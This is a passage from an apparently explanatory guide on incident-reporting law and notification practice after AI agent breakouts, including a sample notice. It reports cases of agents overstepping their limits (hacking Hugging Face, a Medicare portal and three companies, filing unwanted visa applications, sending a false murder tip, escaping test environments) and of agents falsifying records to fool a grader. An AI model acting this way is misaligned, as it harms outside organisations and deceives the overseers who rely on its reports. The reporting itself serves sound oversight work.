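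Three entries may change. The AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until then, Article 73 will apply to almost nothing. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final CIRCIA rule and moved the target to May 2026. Reports to CISA under the law are voluntary until a final rule takes effect. The European Commission has proposed extending GDPR's 72-hour deadline to 96 hours and limiting the duty to notify to breaches that put people at high risk. Organisations should plan for 72 hours unless that proposal becomes law.

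### When an organisation "knows"

A few words in each rule can move a deadline by weeks. SB 53 as enacted counts 15 days from discovery of the incident, but California State Assembly staff described the period as 15 days from the incident itself. For a breach that takes 54 days to detect, like the Medicare breach of June 2026, the staff's version would put the deadline 39 days before anyone knew about the breach.

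European data protection authorities consider an organisation aware once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. It may investigate briefly before the notification period starts, but it can't put off the investigation to gain time. The SEC's rule is more flexible, because the four days start only when the company judges the incident material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company must make that judgement without unreasonable delay.

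None of these tests was written for a monitor that raises an alarm at 03:00 which nobody reads until 08:00. The organisation could argue that it knew nothing until then, and a regulator could reply that it should have had someone on duty. The safest course is to calculate every deadline from the alarm and have lawyers argue for a later start only if the organisation misses one.

### Accidents, attacks and the mispriced seals

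Responders may not know for days whether an attacker caused a cascade. This uncertainty matters less under DORA, which covers any unplanned event that compromises a firm's systems and harms its data or services. GDPR explicitly includes accidental disclosure and loss. The SEC has also said that an accident can be a cybersecurity incident, although its definition refers to "unauthorized" occurrences.

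CIRCIA is harder to apply to agents because it uses the phrase "without lawful authority", which Anthropic objected to in its March filing. A power company whose authorised agent shut down the wrong equipment might therefore have no duty to report under CIRCIA, even after the final rule takes effect.

The seal cascade would probably trigger none of the rules in the table. The factory doesn't develop frontier models, the price file contained no personal data, and a loss of $48,000 is unlikely to be material to a listed company. If the shortage later stopped production at a manufacturer that NIS2 covers, the disruption could be severe enough to require a report. Staff therefore have to repeat the legal check as the consequences grow.

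### A European bank on a Monday morning

Suppose a bank in the EU uses AI agents to answer customers and to prepare and release payments. At 09:00 on Monday 7 December 2026, an employee confirms that agents have emailed account statements to the wrong customers. Nobody knows the cause, but staff halt all outgoing payments because the same error has reached the payment agents.

GDPR's 72-hour deadline and DORA's outer limit of 24 hours start running at once. DORA's four-hour deadline starts only when the bank classifies the incident as major. Under the detailed EU rules, an incident that affects a critical service is major if it crosses two thresholds or involves malicious access to the bank's systems that may lead to data loss. The exposed statements probably cross the threshold for data. At 11:00, payments have been down for two hours, which crosses the threshold for downtime. The bank classifies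 the incident as major at 11:30 and sends its first notice at 15:00.

| Due | Notice | Recipient | What may still be unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Monday, 15:30** | DORA initial notification, four hours after classification | Financial supervisor | The cause, the number of customers, whether an attacker was involved |
| **Thursday, 09:00** | GDPR notification, 72 hours after awareness | Data protection authority | Who opened the statements, and whether other data leaked |
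| **Thursday, 15:00** | DORA intermediate report, 72 hours after the bank sent the first notice | Financial supervisor | Which agent first made the error, and the full cost |
| **Sunday, 10 January 2027** | DORA final report, one month after the intermediate report | Financial supervisor | Little, if the bank kept its logs |

The bank can gain little time by delaying classification. If it classified the incident as major only at 08:00 on Tuesday, the four-hour deadline would fall at noon, but the 24-hour limit would still expire at 09:00. If an incident becomes major after the first day, the bank has four hours from the new classification.

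Sending the first notice early also makes the intermediate report due earlier. A notice sent at 12:00 on Monday would make the report due at 12:00 on Thursday instead of 15:00. Telling the supervisor sooner is worth the earlier deadline, but whoever manages the deadlines has to record when each notice went out as well as when it was due. The intermediate report is due even if nothing has changed.

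GDPR and DORA allow the first notification to be incomplete. On Monday afternoon, the bank can say it has halted payments and has found 40 misdirected statements so far. It should not guess at a total, or call the event an accident before investigators have ruled out an intruder. By Thursday it should at least be able to estimate how many customers were affected, and it can send the data protection authority the rest later.

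Other clocks apply to only some banks or belong to the bank's suppliers:

- **NIS2.** DORA takes the place of NIS2's reporting rules for banks, although a country may require a copy for its cyber response team. A company that runs the bank's cloud servers may owe its own early warning within 24 hours if the incident is significant for its service.
- **The AI Act.** The bank uses the model but doesn't provide it, so any duty under Article 55 falls on the model's developer. A few hours without payments would probably not count as an "irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. The leaked statements might breach duties that protect fundamental rights. If the developer has signed the Code and learns on Monday that its model was involved, it would then have until 22 December.
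- **The SEC.** Most European banks with shares in New York count as foreign issuers. They file what they have disclosed elsewhere and don't have the four-day deadline. An American bank that judged the same incident material on Tuesday 8 December would have until Monday 14 December.

Weekend hours count toward the deadlines. If the employee had confirmed the error at 09:00 on a Friday, the GDPR notice would have been due at 09:00 on Monday. Banks don't get the weekend extension that DORA gives some smaller firms for the first two reports. The bank needs someone who can classify an incident on a Saturday, because the engineers who stopped the agents may not know the thresholds.

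### Why the attack fell below California's threshold

OpenAI owed California no report on the Hugging Face attack, according to state officials. GovAI cites their statement that the attack did not meet the threshold for mandatory reports. SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
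2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour.

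The attack injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage, which rules out the first three categories. KQED gives a second reason, that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. This is less clear, because the exclusion appears only in the fourth category and covers only tests designed to elicit deception. ExploitGym tests hacking, and METR found that agents had falsified records to fool a grader they believed was watching. A lawyer could argue that this belongs in the fourth category, but would also have to show that the deception materially increased the risk of catastrophe. California's officials evidently did not read the law that way.

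The statute's 24-hour rule applies only to a "critical safety incident" that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes it more broadly, as covering any accident that poses such a risk. If an agent is about to open a valve beside a worker and nobody has yet been harmed, the event may fit none of the four categories of critical safety incident, and the 24 hours might not start. That seems like a flaw in a rule about imminent danger.

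New York and Illinois will shorten the deadline in 2027 but keep essentially the same definition. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met that definition. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that SB 53 didn't cover the incidents at Anthropic and Meta or the takeover of a German website by OpenAI's agents. A spokeswoman for Governor Gavin Newsom told the site that the law was designed to be updated as threats change.

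A broader definition would not have made much difference to when California heard about the attack, because the long delay came before OpenAI realised, on 19 and 20 July, that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, and even a 72-hour deadline counted from 19 July would have given it until 22 July.

### The dispute over the EU definition

OpenAI reported the attack to the EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models, but it is unclear whether it had to. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its results: death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Fischer and Presta say the attack arguably had none of these results.

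The Commission's guidelines include cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents. On that reading the attack clearly qualifies, but the guidelines aren't binding, and a court could find that they go beyond the law. The Code of Practice supports the Commission's view, since it sets a five-day deadline for serious breaches, including cyberattacks. OpenAI signed the Code. If it became aware of its models' involvement on 19 or 20 July, the five days would have ended on 24 or 25 July. OpenAI's accounts of the attack don't give the date it notified the AI Office.

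The protection of personal data is a fundamental right in the EU, so a breach that exposed people's data could also be reportable on that ground, even if nobody lost money. How strong this argument is depends on whose data the agents saw. The datasets they are known to have read contained solutions to hacking tests, which support it only weakly.

OpenAI could also argue that Article 55 did not cover most of the agents, because it applies to providers of models on the EU market and those agents ran on an unreleased research model. A report limited to GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model that the other agents ran on, would have left out most of the attack, and the AI Office would have struggled to understand it.

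### What the AI Office is investigating

According to Fischer and Presta, the AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation into the incident. Nemko, a company that tests and certifies products, describes the Commission's first step with the AI labs as a request for information, not a public finding of wrongdoing. Both accounts can be true, because an inquiry normally begins with requests for documents. The Office has not announced that OpenAI broke the law.

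According to Tech Policy Press, the duties on model providers began in 2025, but the Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines until August 2026. The Commission's notice, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, gives the date as 2 August. The attack had ended by then, so OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the Office cannot fine the company for a report it owed in July.

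They would have more trouble with questions the Office asked later. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the law and national security website Lawfare explains that providers face fines for failing to respond to a formal request or sending incomplete or misleading information. The maximum fine under the AI Act is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Office can therefore obtain a full account of the attack without first settling whether it was a "serious incident".

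It is difficult to predict how strictly the Office will enforce the rules, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini wrote on its WSGR Data Advisor site in August. The Office had spent the previous year helping companies comply, and developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to do so.

### The White House's demand for immediate disclosure

The US federal government demanded reports before it had a process for receiving them. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but the form had failed to load. The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force formed at the end of September, then said that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any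 harm (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, also quotes the task force's leaders as warning that "delayed notification" and inadequate corrective action "will not be tolerated". At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force put Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, in charge of building a reporting system to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The meeting also started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

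The only deadline in these accounts is "immediately", and its legal force is doubtful. Fischer and Presta find that no federal law clearly requires companies to report breakouts. The voluntary practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published the day after the meeting include channels for reporting control incidents and near misses. Hoefer points out that the agencies' definition of an incident includes those that affect no one outside the developer. The Hugging Face attack would count as an incident, and the message board that OpenAI's staff saw in June would probably count as at least a near miss.

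In October the task force threatened companies with unspecified consequences for failing to report, but a month later it changed its approach. *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) reports that on 12 November officials urged federal agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for at least 12 months. The officials feared that the existing standards for action after cyber incidents discouraged companies from sharing information.

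On 3 December the White House published voluntary deadlines that it had agreed with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists deadlines for internal safety teams, outside auditors, technical controls and board reviews, but none for reporting incidents. For a company writing a plan in December 2026, the practical choice is to treat a control incident that reaches outside systems as reportable on the day of discovery, even though no federal statute sets that deadline.

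### Reporting near misses

GovAI's September brief recommends that mandatory reporting include near misses. The activity that OpenAI's on-call staff saw on 27 June and let continue is an example of why this could matter. If it had been a reportable near miss, California's 15-day period would have ended on 12 July, the day after agents first reached confidential data at Hugging Face. A 72-hour period would have ended on 30 June. The proposal would therefore have helped only if the deadline had been short, OpenAI's staff had recognised the event as a near miss, and an official had been able to recognise the danger.

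The number of reports depends on which events the definition covers. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes any event that could have caused harm but did not. The paper offers this as a working definition for research and says it may not be usable as it stands. A legal duty to report all such events would cover a great many ordinary agent errors. The definition from NIST, NSA and CISA is narrower but still requires much judgement, because staff have to decide whether a risk was foreseeable.

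In a hypothetical case, 20 developers each report 500 near misses a month. If an official needs half an hour to read each report, reading them all takes 5,000 hours a month, the work of about 31 full-time staff. A serious warning could easily get lost among the 10,000 reports. If the law covers only events in which an agent leaves its intended environment, and those make up 2% of the total, officials receive 200 reports and need 100 hours to read them.

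Reporting also creates work for developers, often for the same people who are trying to stop the agents. Existing EU law offers a compromise. NIS2 lets organisations report near misses voluntarily, and GDPR makes them keep an internal record of every personal data breach, including those too minor to report. An AI law could similarly require developers to log all near misses, report the few that meet a precise test, and let officials inspect the rest.

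### Incidents before release

GovAI also wants the rules to cover models in training, evaluation and internal use. Under California's SB 53, large developers already generally send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary every three months of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, according to the agency's website. These are forecasts of risk, and a developer can send one without mentioning an actual breakout that fell below the threshold.

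OpenAI now supports a wider law. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that in August OpenAI became the first major AI lab to call for changes to SB 53, which it had once opposed. OpenAI wants developers to monitor models in training and evaluation for serious incidents, defined as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but probably not the visa applications, which revealed no confidential information, or the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own server in July, which involved no third party. GovAI's inclusion of near misses could cover the server takeover.

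In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The order revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, but only the legislature can change SB 53's definition.

Some researchers think these proposals are still too narrow. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that a threshold based on computing power can't account for agents, whose risk depends on their autonomy, their tools and where people use them. The developer of a model that anyone can download may never learn what goes wrong with it. Matias and Zhang want reports from the whole supply chain, including companies like the factory. That would bring in failures that no developer sees, but it would also impose paperwork on thousands of firms with no specialist staff.

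### Confidentiality and safe harbour

A useful incident report describes what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards didn't work. Hoefer notes that this information would be just as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor trying to establish what the company knew. A report may also describe an unrepaired flaw, so a government collection of them would be an attractive target for hackers.

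SB 53 deals with this by keeping reports from the public. According to CalMatters (2025), they can't be obtained through public records requests, and even the copies for the legislature and the governor may leave out what a company calls a trade secret. The Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature a report on the incidents it has reviewed, with the first due on 1 January 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). That report may contain little if no breakout met the threshold in 2026. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of implementing SB 53, concludes that California still has to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

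To encourage early and candid reports, GovAI proposes trials of safe harbour arrangements, which limit the legal consequences of reporting. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* argued earlier that protecting developers from liability arising from a reporting scheme would make them less reluctant to take part. It also suggested that developers pay a deposit and get it back in instalments as long as they report in good faith. Unlike a safe harbour alone, this would give them something to lose by staying silent.

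The main objection is that a company could escape responsibility for carelessness by admitting it. NIS2 avoids this with a narrower rule, under which notifying does not in itself increase an organisation's liability, but the organisation remains liable for the incident. The White House's November advice goes further because it concerns enforcement over the incidents as well as the reports. However, it was addressed to federal agencies, so it would not have stopped California from suing OpenAI four days later.

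A legislature could also limit the protection to developers that report within 72 hours of discovery. Prosecutors could not use those developers' first reports against them. They could still use evidence from other sources, including the logs, whether or not a developer reported on time.

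## Notifying staff, affected organisations and the public

The mispriced seals probably wouldn't trigger a legal duty to report, but the factory still told its bank at 10:30, while there was a chance of recovering the money. Statutory deadlines mostly require notice to regulators, but those who can limit the damage are often a bank, a supplier or the owner of a website that an agent has entered. A plan therefore needs its own list of whom to tell, in what order and how quickly.

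### From the first alarm to the final report

The targets below suit an incident at level 3 or 4 on the severity scale proposed earlier. Time is counted from when a suspected incident is declared, unless the table gives another starting point. "Published" marks a target that a company or a law has set. The others are examples that each organisation should replace with times it has achieved in practice.

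| Who hears | Target | Basis | What they do with the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Duty operator** | 5 minutes after the first signal | Illustration; OpenAI's published aim is 30 minutes | Holds outside actions and declares an incident |
| **Incident commander** | 5 minutes | Published by Microsoft, for the most urgent incidents at its fictional retailer | Takes charge |
| **Security and legal staff** | 15 minutes | Illustration | Save evidence and list the legal deadlines |
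| **Executives** | 30 minutes | Illustration | Decide on wide shutdowns and public statements |
| **Staff who work with the agents** | 30 minutes | Illustration | Switch to the fallback |
| **Model and cloud providers** | 30 minutes, or at once if only they can stop the agents | Illustration | Stop the agents and keep their own logs |
| **Affected organisations** | 1 hour after staff have reason to think an agent reached them | Illustration | Close the access and check their systems |
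| **Customers** | 4 hours, if they need to act | Illustration | Change passwords or check their orders |
| **The public** | 24 hours if people need to act, otherwise when the main facts are firm | Illustration; for US-listed companies, the SEC's four business days after a finding of materiality are published | Protect themselves and judge the company |
| **Everyone above, final report** | One month after the first notice | Illustration, modelled on the EU's deadlines for final reports to authorities | Close their own investigations |

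Staff should send each notice without waiting for the one above it to go out. If an agent is changing a supplier's orders, someone should call the supplier before calling the executives.

The half-hour notice to executives is for information, and nobody should wait for a reply before containing the failure. It still has to describe the risks because, as Johnson reports, the October practices call for executives, once they know the risks, to be personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project.

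Ordinary staff need a shorter message. It should name the agents that are off and the outputs nobody should use, say what fallback to use, and tell people not to restart anything or delete files. It should go by phone or through a channel that the agents cannot read or write to, because an agent with access to the company's email could act on the warning or answer it.

Legal review can easily delay notices. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *Keys to Success in Cyber Incident Response in 2026* (2026) recommends deciding before an incident who will respond and how decisions will be made, and preserving legal privilege (the confidentiality of a lawyer's advice) where possible. It also notes that contracts can impose their own notice duties. A plan can speed up notices and help preserve privilege by keeping the facts and the legal analysis in separate documents. Lawyers might then have 15 minutes to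 object to the wording of a factual notice before the commander sends it.

### What the first notice contains

A fixed form for notices, which needs only nine fields, saves time in the first hour and makes it harder to leave out something awkward. CISA's *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024) standardise procedures partly so that several affected organisations can coordinate, and a common form would help with that too.

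| Field | What to write |
|---|---|
| **What happened** | One or two plain sentences, including the fact that an AI agent did it and whether this is confirmed or suspected |
| **When** | The first and last known actions, with the time zone, and when the sender noticed |
| **Systems and accounts** | The names that the recipient uses for them, such as account names and order numbers |
| **What the agents could reach** | Everything that the access allowed, and separately what the records show the agents did |
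| **What has stopped** | The measure, the time and the evidence that it worked |
| **What is unknown** | The open questions that could change what the recipient does |
| **What to do now** | Steps in order of urgency, including which records to keep |
| **Contact** | A named person who answers at any hour, and a way to check that the notice is genuine |
| **Next update** | An exact time, which the sender keeps even without news |

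The fourth field is the easiest to get wrong. If the sender lists only the agent's logged actions, and the logs have gaps, the recipient won't know where else to look. The check in the contact field matters because a message from a stranger asking someone to cancel passwords looks like a scam. Passwords and details of unrepaired flaws don't belong in the notice, but the sender can pass them on by phone.

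### A sample notice and its correction

In this fictional breach, the factory's purchasing agent has used a password it found to enter a supplier's order portal. Staff noticed at 10:05 and declared an incident at 10:10. The factory's communications lead rang the supplier at 10:40 and sent this notice ten minutes later:

> **What happened.** We have confirmed that an AI agent that orders parts for us logged in to your order portal with a password we had not given it. Nobody here told it to do so, and we have no sign of an outside attacker.
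>
> **When.** The first login we know of was at 09:12 UTC today, Tuesday 2 February, and the last was at 10:02. We noticed at 10:05.
>
> **Systems and accounts.** The agent used the account "orders-04" on your order portal.
>
> **What the agent could reach.** That account can read and change all our orders with you. The agent changed one, number 7715. We don't know whether the account can open other customers' orders.
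>
> **What has stopped.** We cut the agent's internet access at 10:20. Our network records show no connection to your portal since then.
>
> **What is unknown.** We don't know whether the agent used other accounts, copied data or scheduled further orders.
>
> **What to do now.** We ask you to cancel the password and all open sessions for "orders-04", put order 7715 on hold, and keep your login records for the past 30 days.
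>
> **Contact.** You can reach Dana Ruiz at any hour. To check that this notice is genuine, you can call the number in our supply contract and ask for her.
>
> **Next update.** We will update you at 15:00 UTC today, even if we have nothing new.

By the afternoon, investigators have found that the agent had also connected by a route that bypassed the gateway. Two statements in the notice were wrong, so the update begins with them:

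> This corrects our notice of 10:50. The agent first logged in at 22:40 UTC yesterday, not at 09:12 today, which was the earliest login we knew of when we wrote. It used two accounts, "orders-04" and "returns-01", but we named only one. **Please cancel the password and sessions for "returns-01" as well, and check your records from 22:40 UTC yesterday onwards.** That account shows the names and addresses of people who have returned goods, and we still do not know whether the agent copied any of them. We have still found no connection to your portal since 10:20. We will send the next update at 10:00 UTC tomorrow.

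The update repeats each wrong statement beside the right one. If the factory had just sent a new version of the notice, an engineer at the supplier might have missed the change and left eleven hours of records unchecked. The first notice asked for 30 days of records, so the error about the start time caused no loss of evidence. The second account also holds personal data, so the supplier's lawyers must now consider a data protection deadline.

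### Eighty-four days at Medicare

OpenAI's handling of the Medicare breach fell short on several of these fields before anyone drafted a notice. Stone (2026) gives the dates in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, during an internal test that asked for figures on the country's spending on medicines. It gained enough access to write files to the server. OpenAI says it discovered this on 11 August, 54 days later. It notified the government on 10 September, 30 days after that.

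The notice went to a general public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, although OpenAI had better ways to reach the government. It had roughly 75 employees in Australia, according to a commercial directory that Stone cites, and since July it had retained a firm with four registered lobbyists. In an email released by DISR (2026), Australia's industry department, the company confidentially briefed officials on its plan to open an Australian office and invited the minister to comment. A senior government figure told Stone that OpenAI's people knew the officials' phone numbers and that it was "mad that they didn't use them".

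The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed the breach to the public at the United Nations in New York on 23 September. OpenAI apologised on 28 September. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI concedes that its models accessed Australian government websites without authorisation in June and that the company "should have handled our response better". Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the breach occurred while it was training an internal model without the safeguards of its public products. Albanese said the company had been constructive and open since the breach became known.

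That explanation accounts for the break-in and perhaps for the 54 days, but not for the following 30 days or the inbox. In Fischer and Presta's summary, the company says of both that it waited to complete its internal investigation when it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. OpenAI conceded at the hearing that it had botched the handling of the incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026). Sam Altman did not attend (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). Kwon promised changes, including immediate incident reporting. A consultant quoted in Dynamic Business' *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business* objected that OpenAI made the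 commitments only when a parliament asked for them. That is slightly unfair, since OpenAI's post eight days earlier already had a section on what it was changing, but that post came after the prime minister's disclosure.

The government has found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, which the portal did not hold. After the breach, Australian officials still had to verify what had happened and bring in the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency. Stone asked how much staff time and outside help this had taken and how much other work it had delayed, but nobody could say.

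### Visa applications, a murder tip and three hacked companies

Anthropic's two cases of agents submitting unwanted forms did less damage, and the company told the recipients faster once it knew. *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the agent that could not load a practice visa form filed one real application in May and nineteen in August. According to Hoefer, Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. The State Department had processed none of the applications and said its systems were never compromised, Hoefer reports. If somebody had noticed the first application in May, Anthropic could have fixed the test before the agent filed the other nineteen.

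The false tip dates from 18 July. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page had a tip form for an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description", although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model's instructions banned logins, purchases and personal data but "did not rule out form submissions". The tip went to spam and never reached an investigator. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

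Philadelphia's police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable" and pointed out that such cases involve "real victims, grieving families". Most of that delay was in detection. Hoefer dates Anthropic's discovery to late September and its notice to the police to early October, so giving notice took at most about two weeks. That is still a long time to wait before telling police that a witness doesn't exist. OpenAI took 30 days to give notice. A company with Anthropic's problem mainly needs better monitoring, while OpenAI also needed a rule about when to give notice.

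Google's Gemini model hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Fischer and Presta report that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for a comment. The three companies may have heard earlier, but anyone else with the same weakness in their systems had no warning. Google also lost the chance to explain the incident before a newspaper did.

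### Contacts in both directions

An organisation can keep a list of contacts for its suppliers, bank and providers, with a deputy for each, and ring every number twice a year. But an agent on the open internet can reach organisations not on that list. Many websites publish a security contact in a security.txt file, and a national cyber agency can often find the right person when the site gives none. Staff should count a notice as delivered only when a person has replied. If nobody answers an email within 30 minutes, they ring, and if that fails for two hours, they ask the cyber agency to pass the message on. This rule is again an illustration. Under it, Services Australia would have received a phone call on the day OpenAI sent its email.

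Outsiders also need a way to report what they see, and NIST, NSA and CISA recommend an inbound channel. It has to reach people who can stop the agents, including at weekends, so it shouldn't lead to a sales desk or customer helpline.

Even a perfect channel would not have helped in Philadelphia. The model presented itself as a person who might know something about the case, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), so an officer who doubted the tip had no reason to suspect an AI company, let alone a particular one. Operators could make their agents traceable by adding the company's name and an emergency contact to every web request. An agent that works around its limits might remove these details, so the gateway should add them after the request leaves the agent.

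### Early notice or confirmed facts

There are some good reasons to wait before sending a notice. A wrong account name or start time sends recipients to the wrong records. Checking these details takes a long time when there is a lot of evidence, and Altman has said that OpenAI has petabytes of logs to work through. False alarms also create work, since a security team has to investigate even a failed attempt. There may also be many notices. Johnson reports that researchers at the companies think hundreds or even thousands of agents may have escaped their test environments over the summer. A lawyer would add that an early, candid notice can be used as evidence in court.

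However, the recipient can do things that the sender cannot, such as cancelling a password or searching the server for files the agent left behind. Some of these steps become impossible with time. Suppose that Services Australia deleted its access logs after 60 days. The records of 18 June would still have existed when OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, but they would have been deleted on 17 August, more than three weeks before OpenAI wrote.

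A rough calculation shows how long it can pay to wait. Let *a* be the chance that the suspected intrusion is real, *r* the recipient's loss for each day without a warning if it is, and *F* the cost to the recipient of investigating a false alarm. Waiting *d* days to find out costs *ard* on average and saves (1 − *a*)*F*. Early notice is therefore better when *d* exceeds

(1 − *a*)*F*/(*ar*).

If a false alarm costs $20,000 and each day without notice costs $1,000, a sender who is 50% sure of an intrusion can justify waiting up to 20 days, and one who is 90% sure can justify about two. If each day costs $10,000 instead, a sender who is 90% sure can justify only about five hours. The dollar figures are invented, but they show that certainty about the intrusion itself matters most. On 11 August OpenAI knew that its agent had been inside the portal. It did not yet know the extent of the damage,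 which a sender can report in an update.

The formula leaves out the danger of notifying too quickly. If the sender isn't sure which organisation an agent entered, a hasty notice may go to the wrong one and reveal the victim's weakness to it. It is worth spending an hour to confirm the recipient, and worth checking the contact details too.

Hugging Face's disclosure of 16 July is also evidence for giving early notice. The disclosure was incomplete, but it led to contact with OpenAI the next day, which a longer private investigation would probably have delayed.

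A company can best answer the objection about mistakes by marking each statement as confirmed or suspected and correcting errors openly. The objection about court cases is harder to answer, because a company that sends notice early does take a legal risk for somebody else's benefit. That risk is a reason for legislators to protect first notices, as the previous section discussed, but a poor reason to leave a victim uninformed, especially since a plaintiff can also use a month of silence as evidence.

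### Practices 8 to 10 and the victims

In the last three of their October practices, NIST, NSA and CISA ask organisations to coordinate with affected parties (practice 8), notify government (9) and share information publicly (10). *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (Healey, 2026) urges policymakers to tie cyber reporting to the public purposes it serves. On that approach, a notice to a victim should help it limit the damage, one to government should help officials see patterns across companies, and a public account should let others learn and hold the company responsible. A plan should keep these purposes separate, because a single text written for all three is likely to reach the victim too late and give officials too little detail.

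Organisations can begin Practice 8 in the first hour, although it is listed after the pre-restart checks. As with evidence and shutdown, the numbering does not show when to start each practice.

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the guidance leaves victims "dangerously exposed". This criticism is largely fair. The practices are voluntary, so victims cannot insist on them, and they are not written for a police force or small company that an agent accidentally affects. In the guidance's defence, practice 8 and the advice on inbound channels do concern victims, and a document for developers is the right place to tell developers to contact victims. NIST also lists sharing incident information as an area for future work.

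Until something firmer exists, potential victims have to plan for themselves. In its readiness checklist, SANS asks whether an organisation's plan covers a breach caused by a vendor's internal test, including whom to call, what to request and what the organisation owes its own customers. The request could ask for:

- the time of every action the agents took on the victim's systems, and the network addresses they used
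- every account and password they tried, whether or not it worked
- a list of the data they copied and where the copies are now
- confirmation that no other copy of the agent is still running, and how the company checked
- the agents' instructions, which may show what they were looking for.

A developer can refuse all of this. Stone observes that AI companies hold almost all the evidence an affected organisation needs, which gives them power over the response and over how blame is assigned. He wants the law to require disclosure, and he wants claims about AI's efficiency to count the work that agents create for other people. A contract can secure the items listed above for a customer or supplier, but only a law could secure them for an organisation without a contract, such as Services Australia.

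### Telling the public

Filing a formal report with an authority does not by itself inform the public or others who might learn from the incident. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from the May workshop, describes information sharing as a continuous exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, aimed at prevention. An incident report is a formal notification to a designated body. Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response* (2026), an industry framework, also treats communication with regulators and sharing with the community as separate tasks.

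The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on best practices for service providers when communicating under pressure* (2026) gives official advice on wording for a related problem, service outages. It summarises advice issued with CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It recommends a communications plan with defined thresholds and audiences, plain language, an analysis of the root cause and technical information for users, all in line with legal requirements. After an agent incident, readers will also want to know whether the agent did what somebody told it to do, and the company should tell them, even if it can only say that it doesn't know yet.

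OpenAI's apology to Australia called the breach "a new kind of cyber incident". That description fits an agent breaking into a government server while looking up spending figures, but organisations already needed to tell a system's owner after entering it without permission. A public statement is more convincing if it doesn't use novelty to explain an ordinary lapse in notification.

The affected organisation should see the statement before publication and have a say in its timing. It may need a day to repair a flaw or warn its customers. It should not have a veto, because it may prefer to keep the breach secret. A plan can set a deadline, for example seven days, after which the company publishes the statement, or a short notice without the technical details if the flaw is still open.

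## Restarting the agents and rehearsing the plan

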